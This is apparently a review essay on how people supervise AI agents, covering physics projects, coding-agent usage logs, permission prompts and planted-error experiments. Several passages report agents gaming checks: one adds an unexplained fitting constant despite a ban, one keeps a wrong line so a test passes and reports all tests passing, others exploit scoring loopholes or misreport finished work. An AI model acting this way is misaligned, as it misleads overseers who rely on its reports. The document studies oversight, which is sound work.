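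The number 0.27 appeared nowhere in the established program, and no derivation produced it. It made the formula fit one set of cosmological assumptions. Nguyen had also required tests under other assumptions, but these didn't expose the problem. When the number was set to zero, three outputs that should have been accurate without it were off by more than 1%, which suggested that it was compensating for an error elsewhere. Nguyen then asked what the number represented in the theory, and the agent confirmed that it represented nothing. One part of the calculation still treated the blurring as equal in all directions. Correcting that took three lines of code, and all nine outputs then passed without an adjustable number.

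Nguyen concludes that how the project was supervised mattered more than the model's ability. One project can't establish that, because the supervisor and the model family stayed the same throughout. The counts are also uncertain, because the log records each fix but not who proposed it, so the credit rests on Nguyen's memory and the agent's review of the log. The appendix lists 11 issues as the agent's own work, not 10, and one of them is the introduction of 0.27. Nguyen says that 13 to 15 issues would be a defensible total. Nguyen also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the account includes no case where the physicist interrupted good work or misdirected the agent.

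### Counting who catches what

A complete transcript makes a scientist's own mistakes easier to find. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. The researchers kept every message from more than 50 hours of work. One scientist directed a team of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 as they mapped thin films of nanoparticles. A lead agent passed instructions to specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the images, chose where to measure next and drew live plots. Claude Opus 5.5 then went through the transcripts to identify who had introduced each error and who had first caught it. These are the totals for the three experiments.

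| | Errors introduced | Errors caught first |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 176 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 159 |
| Source not found in the messages | 36 | – |

The scientist caught 53 of the 335 errors that the agents introduced, about one in six, and the agents caught the rest. The agents also caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors. Most of those were slips, such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value off by a factor of ten. In one case, the scientist gave an inaccurate distance from the sample to the detector, and the analysis agent caught the error using a calibration measurement.

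These figures don't show what share of errors were caught, because the audit found errors through the messages that corrected them and has no record of those that everybody missed. It also counts a misread file the same as a faulty measurement, and in each experiment about a third or more of the corrections changed only a belief and required no repair. The audit is fairly reliable at reconstructing who introduced, caught and fixed an error. Two OpenAI models confirmed 84% and 79% of its reconstructions, and a human checker confirmed 18 out of a sample of 21.

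The scientist often caught faults by looking at the plots. Once, the scientist had set the smallest step between measurements to 0.01 mm and the lead agent had confirmed the setting, but the points on the map stayed on a 0.05 mm grid. Anyone who compared the map with the setting could have noticed. Noticing other faults required knowledge of the material. The scientist saw that the measurements were drifting toward regions where the particles formed hexagons, when the aim was to study the layered regions. The scientist also noticed that the analysis was reporting orientations for images that had no valid peak to measure them from. Luthra and colleagues suggest that agent and human reviewers complement each other, with agents diagnosing faults from code and logs while the human checks whether the output makes physical sense. Because the study involved only one scientist, they can't separate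 the value of expertise in general from one person's habits.

*AgentDS Technical Report* gives a broader but less detailed picture, drawn from business data. It describes a ten-day competition in October 2025 in which 29 teams, free to use any AI tools, worked on up to 17 prediction problems from six industries. Several teams reported that they had started with autonomous agents and then gone back to directing the AI step by step. Some worked out for themselves why a model was performing badly, then asked the AI to carry out the fix. Participants working on hospital data compared vital signs with medically normal ranges, which the data didn't include. Others added lenders' rules about credit risk.

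The teams also rejected suggestions. Some found that AI agents kept proposing elaborate ways of processing the data that lowered their scores. Others chose a model with a slightly worse score on the practice data because the gap between practice and test results suggested that the better-scoring model was fitted too closely to the examples, a problem they would have missed by simply taking the highest score.

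AI systems working without people would have placed between 9th and 14th among the 29 teams. The best AI system scored 0.51, compared with 0.86 for the best team and 0.156 for the median team. The median was low partly because teams got zero for any problem they skipped.

The competition favoured domain knowledge by design. The organisers generated artificial data on which standard methods would perform poorly, and hid some of the useful information in images and documents. They also gave each agent 10 minutes per problem, while the teams had 10 days and up to 100 submissions. Every team could use AI, so there was no group of people working without it. The results therefore can't support the report's claim that people and AI together beat either alone.

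### Newer models

Opus 4.5 and the other models that Schwartz used are now well behind the best available, and in some recent cases the specialist contributed little. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an attempt to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a result in geometry that mathematicians had already proved. Three mathematicians gave GPT-6 Astra Pro many rounds of guidance and got no solution. Pharos, a system that divides a problem among several copies of GPT-6 Astra and has every step checked, solved it in just under 20 hours with no human help. Expert hints at the start cut that to 11 hours and 38 minutes. Unlike the guided chatbot, Pharos had a way of organising the work, and it had far more computing time.

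In a related project, an agent found a counterexample to a conjecture in combinatorics, as instructed, but didn't notice that its construction was relevant to a second conjecture. The human authors generalised the construction and refuted both conjectures.

Physicists have also seen an agent improve on their own published work. In *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026) describe asking an agent to improve their model of how a defect in a crystal absorbs and emits light. Their model had nine energy levels. The agent tried 101 alternatives over four days and chose one with eleven levels, which reduced the error from 2.13 to 0.83 on the group's own measure.

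Adding levels will make almost any model fit better, so the group also tested promising models on measurements withheld from them. The agent rejected six models with new best scores, five because they predicted the withheld measurements worse and one because it was physically inconsistent. It also warned that one ratio in its chosen model was slightly outside the range implied by experiments, and that two of the levels had no counterpart yet in theory. These warnings resemble the question Nguyen had to ask about 0.27, but in this project the physicists had instructed the agent, in its working procedures, to check physical plausibility.

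The same group still had to step in on other projects. During a six-day project to design a microwave device, the agent ran unattended for up to 27 hours at a time, but they twice corrected its understanding of the physics. In a search for control pulses, progress stalled after about three hours, and a person gave the agent one simple instruction, to consult the literature, which took much less expertise than Nguyen's intervention. Reed and colleagues haven't measured how much their procedures contribute, and the device and the pulses have so far been tested only in simulation.

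Sometimes the mistake is the person's. *Infinity Machine* (2026), on an AI system that runs research projects, reports that agents found several faults in the operator's setup, including a checking program that crashed because someone had left placeholders in it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents carried out two projects with only logistical help, then reviewed their own work and identified much the same weaknesses as the human experts did. In one project, both the agents and the experts objected that the agents had hand-picked the traits they studied. An expert who read the agents' review would have learned of that problem without having to find it.

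Newer models still make some of the old mistakes. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes a staged programming task in which an agent took over code containing a line that returned 9 for one input. The line was wrong, but it made a faulty test pass, and a simulated colleague had pushed for it. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and reported that the test now failed. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised that 9 was wrong but kept the line and handed in the work with a note saying that all tests passed. The note also mentioned the line, so a person could have caught the problem without knowing the subject, but only by reading the whole note.

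Other gaps in an agent's knowledge of physics may leave no sign in the record of its work, according to the failure analysis in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of agents on complete physics research projects. The paper describes agents that listed sources of error in an experiment with Rydberg atoms, which are atoms in a very highly excited state, but left out the atoms' decay, which a specialist in atomic physics would naturally consider.

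Other AI systems are taking over some of the checking that specialists used to do, with mixed results. Liu and two collaborators obtained an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real, then found one using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OSVerify also found a significant mistake in each of eleven papers that OpenAI had released. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the papers' main conclusions survived. Liu built these systems with collaborators and chose which cases to present, but the Manin example is enough to show that a draft can pass a dozen AI reviews and still contain an error.

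### Warning signs and working rules

The cases contain two sorts of clue that a supervisor could act on.

| Any careful reader could see | Took subject knowledge |
|---|---|
| The agent declares a stage finished with half its tasks undone | The agent has skipped a check that is standard in the field |
| The agent writes "verified" but shows no working | The uncertainty band leaves out a variation that matters |
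| A formula in the draft differs from the one in the agent's notes | A natural-looking formula belongs to a different physical system |
| Each repair makes another result worse, session after session | The design treats an effect as equal in all directions when it isn't |
| A constant has no stated source | A constant corresponds to nothing in the theory |
| The plotted points ignore a setting that the agent confirmed | The analysis reports an orientation where there is no valid peak |
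| The code makes an exception for a single input | The error analysis omits a cause that specialists would expect |
| The summary says that all tests pass, but the notes mention a wrong answer | The model ignores what counts as a normal value, such as a healthy pulse |

The signs on the left usually show that something is wrong but not what, which can be enough to justify calling a specialist. But several of them appear only in code or working notes, so a user who reads just the final document would miss them.

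Nobody has measured how often these signs also appear in sound work. Many correct programs contain a constant with no stated source, so the signs are better reasons to question the agent than to overrule it. The list also comes from a handful of projects, most of them in physics, and is least likely to include the failures that leave the fewest signs.

Both physicists wrote working rules based on their experience, but some helped less than they had hoped. Schwartz added an instruction to Claude's settings that it must either show a calculation or say "I don't know". Such instructions helped a little, but not enough. Nguyen banned fudge factors, but the agent added one anyway. The ban became useful when Nguyen turned it into a test, which was to set the constant to zero and ask where it came from. Nguyen now recommends running that test automatically on every tuned number before the agent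 can save its work.

Testing under varied conditions is good practice, but it catches a problem only if one of those conditions exposes it. It missed 0.27, but it worked well in the search for control pulses. The top-scoring pulse sequence beat the published benchmark by a factor of almost a thousand in simulation. When the physicists added a little random variation between the particles, which the scoring had left out, that sequence did worse than the benchmark. Another sequence, about 30 times better than the benchmark on the original score, still beat it at every level of variation they tried. The physicists needed to know how real samples differ from simulated ones to choose that test.

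The shared log in Nguyen's project stopped the agent from returning to problems it had already solved. But because no two attempts were the same, the log didn't show that 33 sessions of orderly, well-documented work were unproductive. Nguyen proposes calling in a person after 5 to 10 sessions without steady improvement, a rule that a manager who knows no physics could apply. It would have flagged the problem at around session 30 instead of session 56.

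Reading an agent's notes can also help an operator notice a problem sooner. *Infinity Machine* reports four incidents in which agents exploited a loophole in the scoring. In two of them, the agents had described the loophole in their notes before the operator found it in the scores.

Some specialists prefer to do the writing themselves. The mathematics paper *Entropic rates from eigenfunction structure for ×2 ×3* (2026) used several Claude models, up to Fable 5.1, to rule out bad ideas and keep track of constants. Its authors wrote the manuscript line by line so that they would verify each step as they went, and had Claude check every line after they had written it.

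## Usage logs: when people interrupt an AI agent, and who recovers from trouble

Unlike the physicists who have published accounts of supervising an agent, most users never write about it, but the companies that make the agents have records of their sessions. In June 2026 Anthropic reported on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. People who understood their task better got better results, though most of the difference was between people who knew very little about the task and people with a working grasp of it.

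### Expertise and success

Anthropic had no independent measure of what its users knew, so it had Claude read each transcript and rate how well the person seemed to know the task, on a five-level scale from novice to expert. Claude considered how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and who tended to correct whom.

AI classifiers also judged each session's outcome. A session was a verified success if the person appeared to have done what they set out to do and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a change saved to the project's history) or the person's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if there was firm evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test, several attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. People can often fix such problems, so a session could hit trouble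 and still succeed.

The rates below come from comparing sessions on the same subject, in the same month, with the same kind of work and a similar estimated value. The comparison also separates people with software jobs from everyone else. An abandoned session is one that failed without producing any code.

| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions: verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
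| All sessions: at least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Troubled sessions: verified success | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions: at least partial success | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Troubled sessions: abandoned | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Intermediate users reached verified success at least 13 percentage points more often than novices, while success rates from the intermediate level up were within 5 points of each other. In troubled sessions, intermediate users reached at least partial success about as often as experts. Anthropic concludes that working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit.

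Experts also handed over work in larger pieces. Each of their instructions led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices. Experts therefore have more to check each time.

Having a coding job made much less difference. People in software-related occupations reached verified success in 30% of their sessions, and people in other occupations in 26%. In sessions that produced code, the rates were 34% and 29%, and each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic suggests this may be partly because managers are more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they wanted.

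The contrast between domain knowledge and occupation is probably somewhat exaggerated. Claude inferred occupations from clues such as file names and vocabulary, and could do so in only about 70% of sessions. Mistakes would tend to make the occupations look more alike. People also choose what to attempt, and a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses in contracts may be easier to get right than an engineer's repair to a live system. Most importantly, the expertise rating is based on what the person did in the same session, so unlike occupation, it can depend on how the session went.

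### The trouble with reading success from a transcript

The study cannot show that experts correct an agent more often than novices, because the rating already treats corrections as a sign of expertise. The rating also overlaps with the measure of success. Asking Claude to run tests makes a person look more expert, and passing tests count as hard evidence that the session succeeded. An equally knowledgeable person who never mentioned tests could end up with equally good code but a lower rating and no verified success. Claude also rated people after reading the whole transcript, so a person whose project was going badly may have looked less competent than they were. Rating people on their first message alone, or on earlier sessions, would avoid much of this.

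The looser measure of success doesn't require hard evidence, so the problem with tests affects it less. Novices are still about 14 points behind on this measure, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The size of the gap remains uncertain.

Unnoticed failures that get counted as successes are a bigger problem. If the hospital manager in the earlier example had thanked the agent for the misleading charts, that would have counted as hard evidence of success, and the session could have been classified as a verified success. Novices presumably miss more of these failures than experts do, which would inflate novices' measured success and understate the benefit of expertise.

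The comparison of troubled sessions has a related weakness. If an expert spots a subtle fault and complains, the transcript contains evidence of failure, but if a novice accepts the same fault, it doesn't, and the session is left out of the comparison. The experts' troubled sessions may therefore include many subtle faults, while the novices' may be mostly errors and crashes that anyone could see.

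In ordinary chat, users don't complain about most failures. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it found failures in about 62,600. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and in another 9% the signs were mixed. A monitoring system that relied on complaints would have caught only the remaining 12%. The 79% is partly due to short conversations, since in 63% of the full sample the user sent only one message and so had no later turn in which to object. In longer conversations, the share of failures with no overt sign fell to 50%.

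Potts and Sudhof also reran 2,000 of the single-message requests on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The newer models failed much less often, but the great majority of their failures were still invisible. We can learn little about today's users from that second result, because no user saw the new answers or had a chance to complain about them.

Checking the finished work separately helps show what transcripts miss. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions, most of them from Claude Code, from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. It linked the sessions to the code that developers committed, then used an automated scanner to look for security weaknesses. The scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent had written more than 99% of the committed code, 0.15 where people and agents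 had shared the writing, and 0.12 where people had written everything.

Developers in all three groups objected to the agent's output about equally often, after roughly 46% of their prompts, but those who left nearly all the writing to the agent committed code with three to four times as many flagged weaknesses per line as the others. The groups differ in other ways, because people choose which projects to hand over entirely, and a scanner can flag harmless code. Still, the result is what one would expect if users mostly object to problems they can see.

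Even when a failure leaves a trace, a model can misread it. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. The search returned 29,896 candidates, but a second pass rejected 46% of them. The researchers read a sample and found cases where the developer had never complained, and others where GPT-5.4 had attributed problems to the agent even though the log didn't contain enough information to explain them. After the second pass, human reviewers accepted about 93% of a sample of 200.

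Anthropic checked its classifiers against automatic records, such as whether any lines of code had changed, and against a stronger reference model. But it acknowledges that some sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

### Interruptions and automatic approval

People also gain experience with the agent itself. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic compared people by how many Claude Code sessions they had run. Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%.

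Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had run about 10 sessions. (A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a message and stopping.) Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Beginners who check each action in advance rarely need to stop one halfway through, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

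That explanation is plausible, but others also fit. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. They are also unusually heavy users. The comparison covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who gave up on the program early never reached that count, and they may have differed from the start.

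The number of interruptions also depends on the agent. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A person may interrupt less because the agent has improved or because they have stopped watching, and the count alone doesn't show which.

People mostly intervene after the agent has stopped. The median turn in Anthropic's study lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to read the output, notice a fault and act on it. Baumann and colleagues found that developers interrupted Claude Code in roughly 4.5% of turns but pushed back about ten times as often, by correcting the result, rejecting it or reporting that it didn't work. Studies that count only interruptions therefore miss most interventions.

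Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes mislabeled actions as having human involvement. The difference may mean that people do less step-by-step checking on the tasks where an error would be hardest to trace.

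Most of this evidence comes from software, where users can often test a result before relying on it. Anthropic expects the shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent to happen more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it.

### Permission prompts

People approve nearly everything an agent asks to do. Claude Code users were accepting 93% of permission prompts in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About 62% of users had also at some point turned the checks off or told the program to stop asking about terminal commands.

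An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of actions if 97% were harmless. To measure how often people catch dangerous actions, researchers have to plant actions that they know to be dangerous.

Partway through a coding session, Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers a permission prompt that displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Just 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

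The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for an automated check to replace manual approval. It gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. But the artificial setting doesn't easily explain why the catch rate fell during a session, since the setting didn't change. The fall fits Bainbridge's warning about watching for rare events.

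Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, a much higher rate than for its other permission prompts. Some of those rejections are probably requests for changes to a reasonable plan. Even so, people can compare a plan with what they wanted, and plans come up less often. Judging a terminal command can require technical knowledge, and a developer may see dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day.

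Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords, without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

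Developers who knew about the risks didn't review agents' actions more closely either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of any. This could be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also click through more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

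Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were less likely to approve actions without careful review for four of the seven action types, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Diffs may help by giving people something specific to look at. All of these answers are self-reported, though, so developers who believe they review carefully may be wrong.

### Why people step in

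In Anthropic's February study of a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had received enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). An interruption is therefore weak evidence that the user caught a mistake.

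Expertise probably matters most when people interrupt to correct the agent, but Anthropic doesn't separate faults anyone could have noticed from those that took expertise to notice. Other studies suggest that people step in largely because the agent isn't doing what they asked. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they requested (51%). Fewer mentioned risky or destructive commands (34%).

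Tang and colleagues found much the same in the 16,118 objections that passed their checks. Some objections fell into more than one category. In 38%, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted. One agent, for instance, took a request for pagination to mean endless scrolling, when the developer wanted separate pages. Faulty code accounted for 18%, which is probably too low, because a developer who quietly fixes a small bug leaves no objection in the log.

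People who give an instruction know what they meant better than any outside expert does. They can often see that the agent has ignored it without understanding the agent's code. This helps explain why people in so many occupations can direct a coding agent, but it doesn't protect them when the agent does what they asked in a subtly wrong way. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

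People also step in on tasks that need no specialist knowledge. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each with an agent that could operate a browser. Everyone did the same 10 tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and chose another 10. The participants could pause the agent, take over and hand control back. On average, they performed 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in each shared task and 0.9 of the 7 steps in each task they chose.

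Guo and colleagues sorted the reasons into three kinds.

- Participants corrected errors, as when the agent clicked the wrong item or repeated the same useless action.
- They steered the agent towards their preferences, which they hadn't always stated. Some realised that they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one.
- They helped with web pages that the agent couldn't operate reliably, such as those with complicated menus or tests for telling humans from bots. Some also took over in advance to avoid a mistake that they couldn't undo.

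The researchers then grouped the participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did, when they did it and whether they gave control back.

| Pattern | How the person behaves |
|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely steps in and lets the agent finish most tasks alone |
| Hands-on | Steps in often and does a lot of the work, handing control back some of the time |
| Collaborative | Steps in selectively and fairly early, then returns control |
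| Takeover | Steps in seldom and late, and usually finishes the task personally |

The researchers set the number of groups at four, and each group is small because the study had only 20 participants, so other studies may divide people differently. The patterns also aren't enough to tell who supervised well, since a hands-off user may have judged correctly that the agent needed no help or may have failed to notice that it did. Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would step in, and built one into the agent so that it asked for help at those moments. Sixteen people rated this version 36.8% higher on average than earlier participants had rated the original.

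Wu and colleagues similarly found large differences between people. Developers' general habits accounted for 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave an agent, while the type of work accounted for only 2%. If people chose their level of supervision mainly by how likely the agent was to fail at each kind of work, the type of work would probably matter more. Developers who gave the agent more independence also tended to review its actions less closely, and they didn't use more safeguards to make up for it.

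### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also bring the user in by asking a question. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), then to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or other access (12%), and get approval before acting (11%).

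Baumann and colleagues found the opposite of Anthropic's result. In their logs, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, while it asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2%. They were surprised that their figure for questions was so much lower than Anthropic's. The developers who publish their logs may not be typical, and their sessions run to September 2026, months after Anthropic's study. The two groups may also have counted different things, since several of the reasons on Anthropic's list aren't ordinary requests for clarification. The disagreement matters because Anthropic treats the questions as evidence that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty.

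A high rate of questions wouldn't show that an agent asks when it is about to fail, because the agent might ask about trivial choices and then carry on past a serious mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. To test whether an agent asks when it should, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer.

Users' wishes are only a partial guide to when an agent should ask, because people are unlikely to request a warning about a silent failure they have never noticed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted a check-in before the agent changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when their instructions were ambiguous. They tended to want check-ins for problems they had already experienced. Of the developers who had intervened because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted it to pause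 when that happened, compared with 20% of the rest.

Agents rarely appear to fix problems unprompted. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9% of their episodes. In 91% of those resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. The agent corrected itself in 3%, and the developer took over in the rest. These figures understate how often agents correct themselves, because the data include only episodes in which a developer objected and so omit mistakes the agent fixed before anyone complained. Self-correction was more common, at about 20% of resolved cases, when the agent had run a command incorrectly, probably because the computer returns an error message straight away.

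A user who relies on the agent's own account of its work can be misled. In 23% of the episodes, the agent had misreported what it had done, for example by saying that a feature worked when the developer could see that it didn't. The share of such episodes rose between February 2025 and April 2026, even as objections of all kinds became less frequent. Some of that rise may reflect a shift toward terminal sessions, where misreporting makes up a larger share of objections. The increase was not statistically significant within terminal sessions or editor sessions alone. The count also includes only false reports that a developer noticed and objected to, so it omits any that developers believed.

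## Experiments: do experts notice when the AI is wrong?

Researchers can count the mistakes that people miss in experiments with planted errors, but not in usage logs. In two experiments published in 2026, one with doctors and medical students and one with teachers, participants caught roughly half of the planted errors. Two others found that experts often go along with an AI even when they have what they need to disagree with it.

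### How many errors experts catch

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Each recording came with a recommendation from an AI system, and participants had read that the system was 96% accurate in testing. But the researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the graphs on the screen came from a different recording than the audio, which gave participants an extra clue.

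After seeing the recommendations, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants could be right only by rejecting it. Their 58% accuracy in that block is therefore the share of errors they caught. Tossing a coin would have caught 50%. Anyone who realised that the system was now always wrong could have caught every error by choosing the opposite answer each time.

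In the first block, participants rejected too many correct recommendations. The system alone would have scored 90%, but participants scored 81%. Only one of the ten recommendations was wrong, so on average they must have rejected between 10% of the correct ones, if nobody caught the wrong one, and 21%, if everybody did. The break-even formula predicts this kind of loss when reviewers overrule an accurate system too readily.

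Half of the participants also classified each recording before they saw the recommendation. Their unaided accuracy didn't change significantly from block to block, so the recordings probably weren't getting harder. In the last three blocks, people who had seen the recommendations did better than the system alone but worse than people working unaided. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone. Participants missed the first standard in the first block and the second standard in the other three.

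A real malfunction would probably look different. In the experiment, the system went from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings, always in the same order, while a hospital's system might drift slowly or fail only for some patients. Doctors would also have the patient in front of them and could check the pulse and medical history, which could make an error easier to notice, but they would be busier and more tired. Because the mismatched graphs appeared only in the last block, the experiment also can't separate their effect from that of the wrong recommendations.

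Experts caught the AI's errors no more often in a study of teaching videos. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) describe a system that scores such videos using three AI agents, all running on Gemini 3 Flash. They recruited 12 people with degrees and teaching experience from universities in Taiwan. The raters first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Then they saw the AI's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers warned them in the instructions that "the assistant can be wrong" but didn't mention replacing some of its scores with ones at least two points higher or lower.

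Dong and colleagues analysed 26 of these planted errors. They counted an error as caught when a rater's agreement was 1 or 2 out of 5. By this measure, raters caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught undeserved praise somewhat more often than undeserved criticism (51% versus 40%). Larger errors were easier to catch, but raters still missed 45% of the largest, where the researchers had moved a score from one end of the scale to the other.

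Those two rates are close to the ones assumed earlier for a hypothetical novice, who could improve a model's results only if the model was less than 80% accurate. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes two possible answers, and these raters used a five-point scale.

Raters seem to have been unsure about many of the errors they missed. Their average agreement with planted errors was 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for correct scores. In a random pairing of a planted error with a correct score, the rater would have agreed less with the error about 77% of the time. Dong and colleagues suggest treating disagreement as a reason for further review, so that doubts too weak for a rater to act on alone would still be of some use.

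Some of the misses may also be differences of opinion. The raters agreed with one another only moderately before they saw the AI's scores, and one researcher, who had read the AI's comments, decided which scores were correct. But replacing that researcher's decisions with the raters' own average scores barely changed how well the raters told planted errors from correct scores.

The bigger limitation for studying domain expertise is that Dong and colleagues removed planted errors that a rater would have needed outside knowledge to identify. The 44% is therefore how often teachers recognised a bad assessment of a video they had just watched. One video also contained a real mistake that did take outside knowledge to identify. Its narrator said that cells copy their DNA in prophase I, the first stage of a type of cell division called meiosis, when they do so before meiosis begins. The AI flagged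 this, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough about the subject to judge. A biology teacher would have had a much better chance of noticing the mistake.

### Seeing an error and leaving it in place

People can also know that a result is wrong but correct only part of the error. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher received a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a list showing which of the five answers were right. The exercise had either four right answers, which deserved a mark of 8, or one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the rest that an AI had, then asked each teacher what mark the work deserved.

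A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been three points off. When the mark was too low, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 22%. When the mark was too high, the distances were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

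Because the list gave the answer away, this experiment tested whether teachers would overrule a mark, not whether they could tell it was wrong. The AI label explains only a small part of the error they left uncorrected, since even teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague stopped well short of the fair mark. When the mark was too high, some may have done this deliberately, as several commented that real marking takes account of things like illness and learning difficulties.

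Goulas and colleagues think that teachers let the harsh mark stand because they saw the AI as competent, and they estimate that this explains about 73% of the label's effect. This explanation is less well supported than the label's effect on harsh marks. Teachers rated the AI's ability *lower* than a colleague's, whether the mark was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. The researchers also asked about ability only after the teachers had chosen a mark, so some teachers may have been justifying the choice they had already made.

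The raters in Dong and colleagues' study also kept most of their scores, changing them in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was correct. A rater whose own score is right should keep it when the AI's is wrong, so the low rate of change after planted errors doesn't show that raters failed to act on what they had noticed. When they did change a score in response to a planted error, they moved toward the false score only about one time in six.

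Missing an error did little harm in this study because the raters already had scores of their own. The hospital manager in the earlier example has no other analysis to use, so accepting the AI's analysis means accepting its error too. The raters' reluctance to change their scores also limited how much they could gain from the AI when it was right. Their average error on unaltered scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's assessment, though some of that improvement may come from scoring the same videos a second time.

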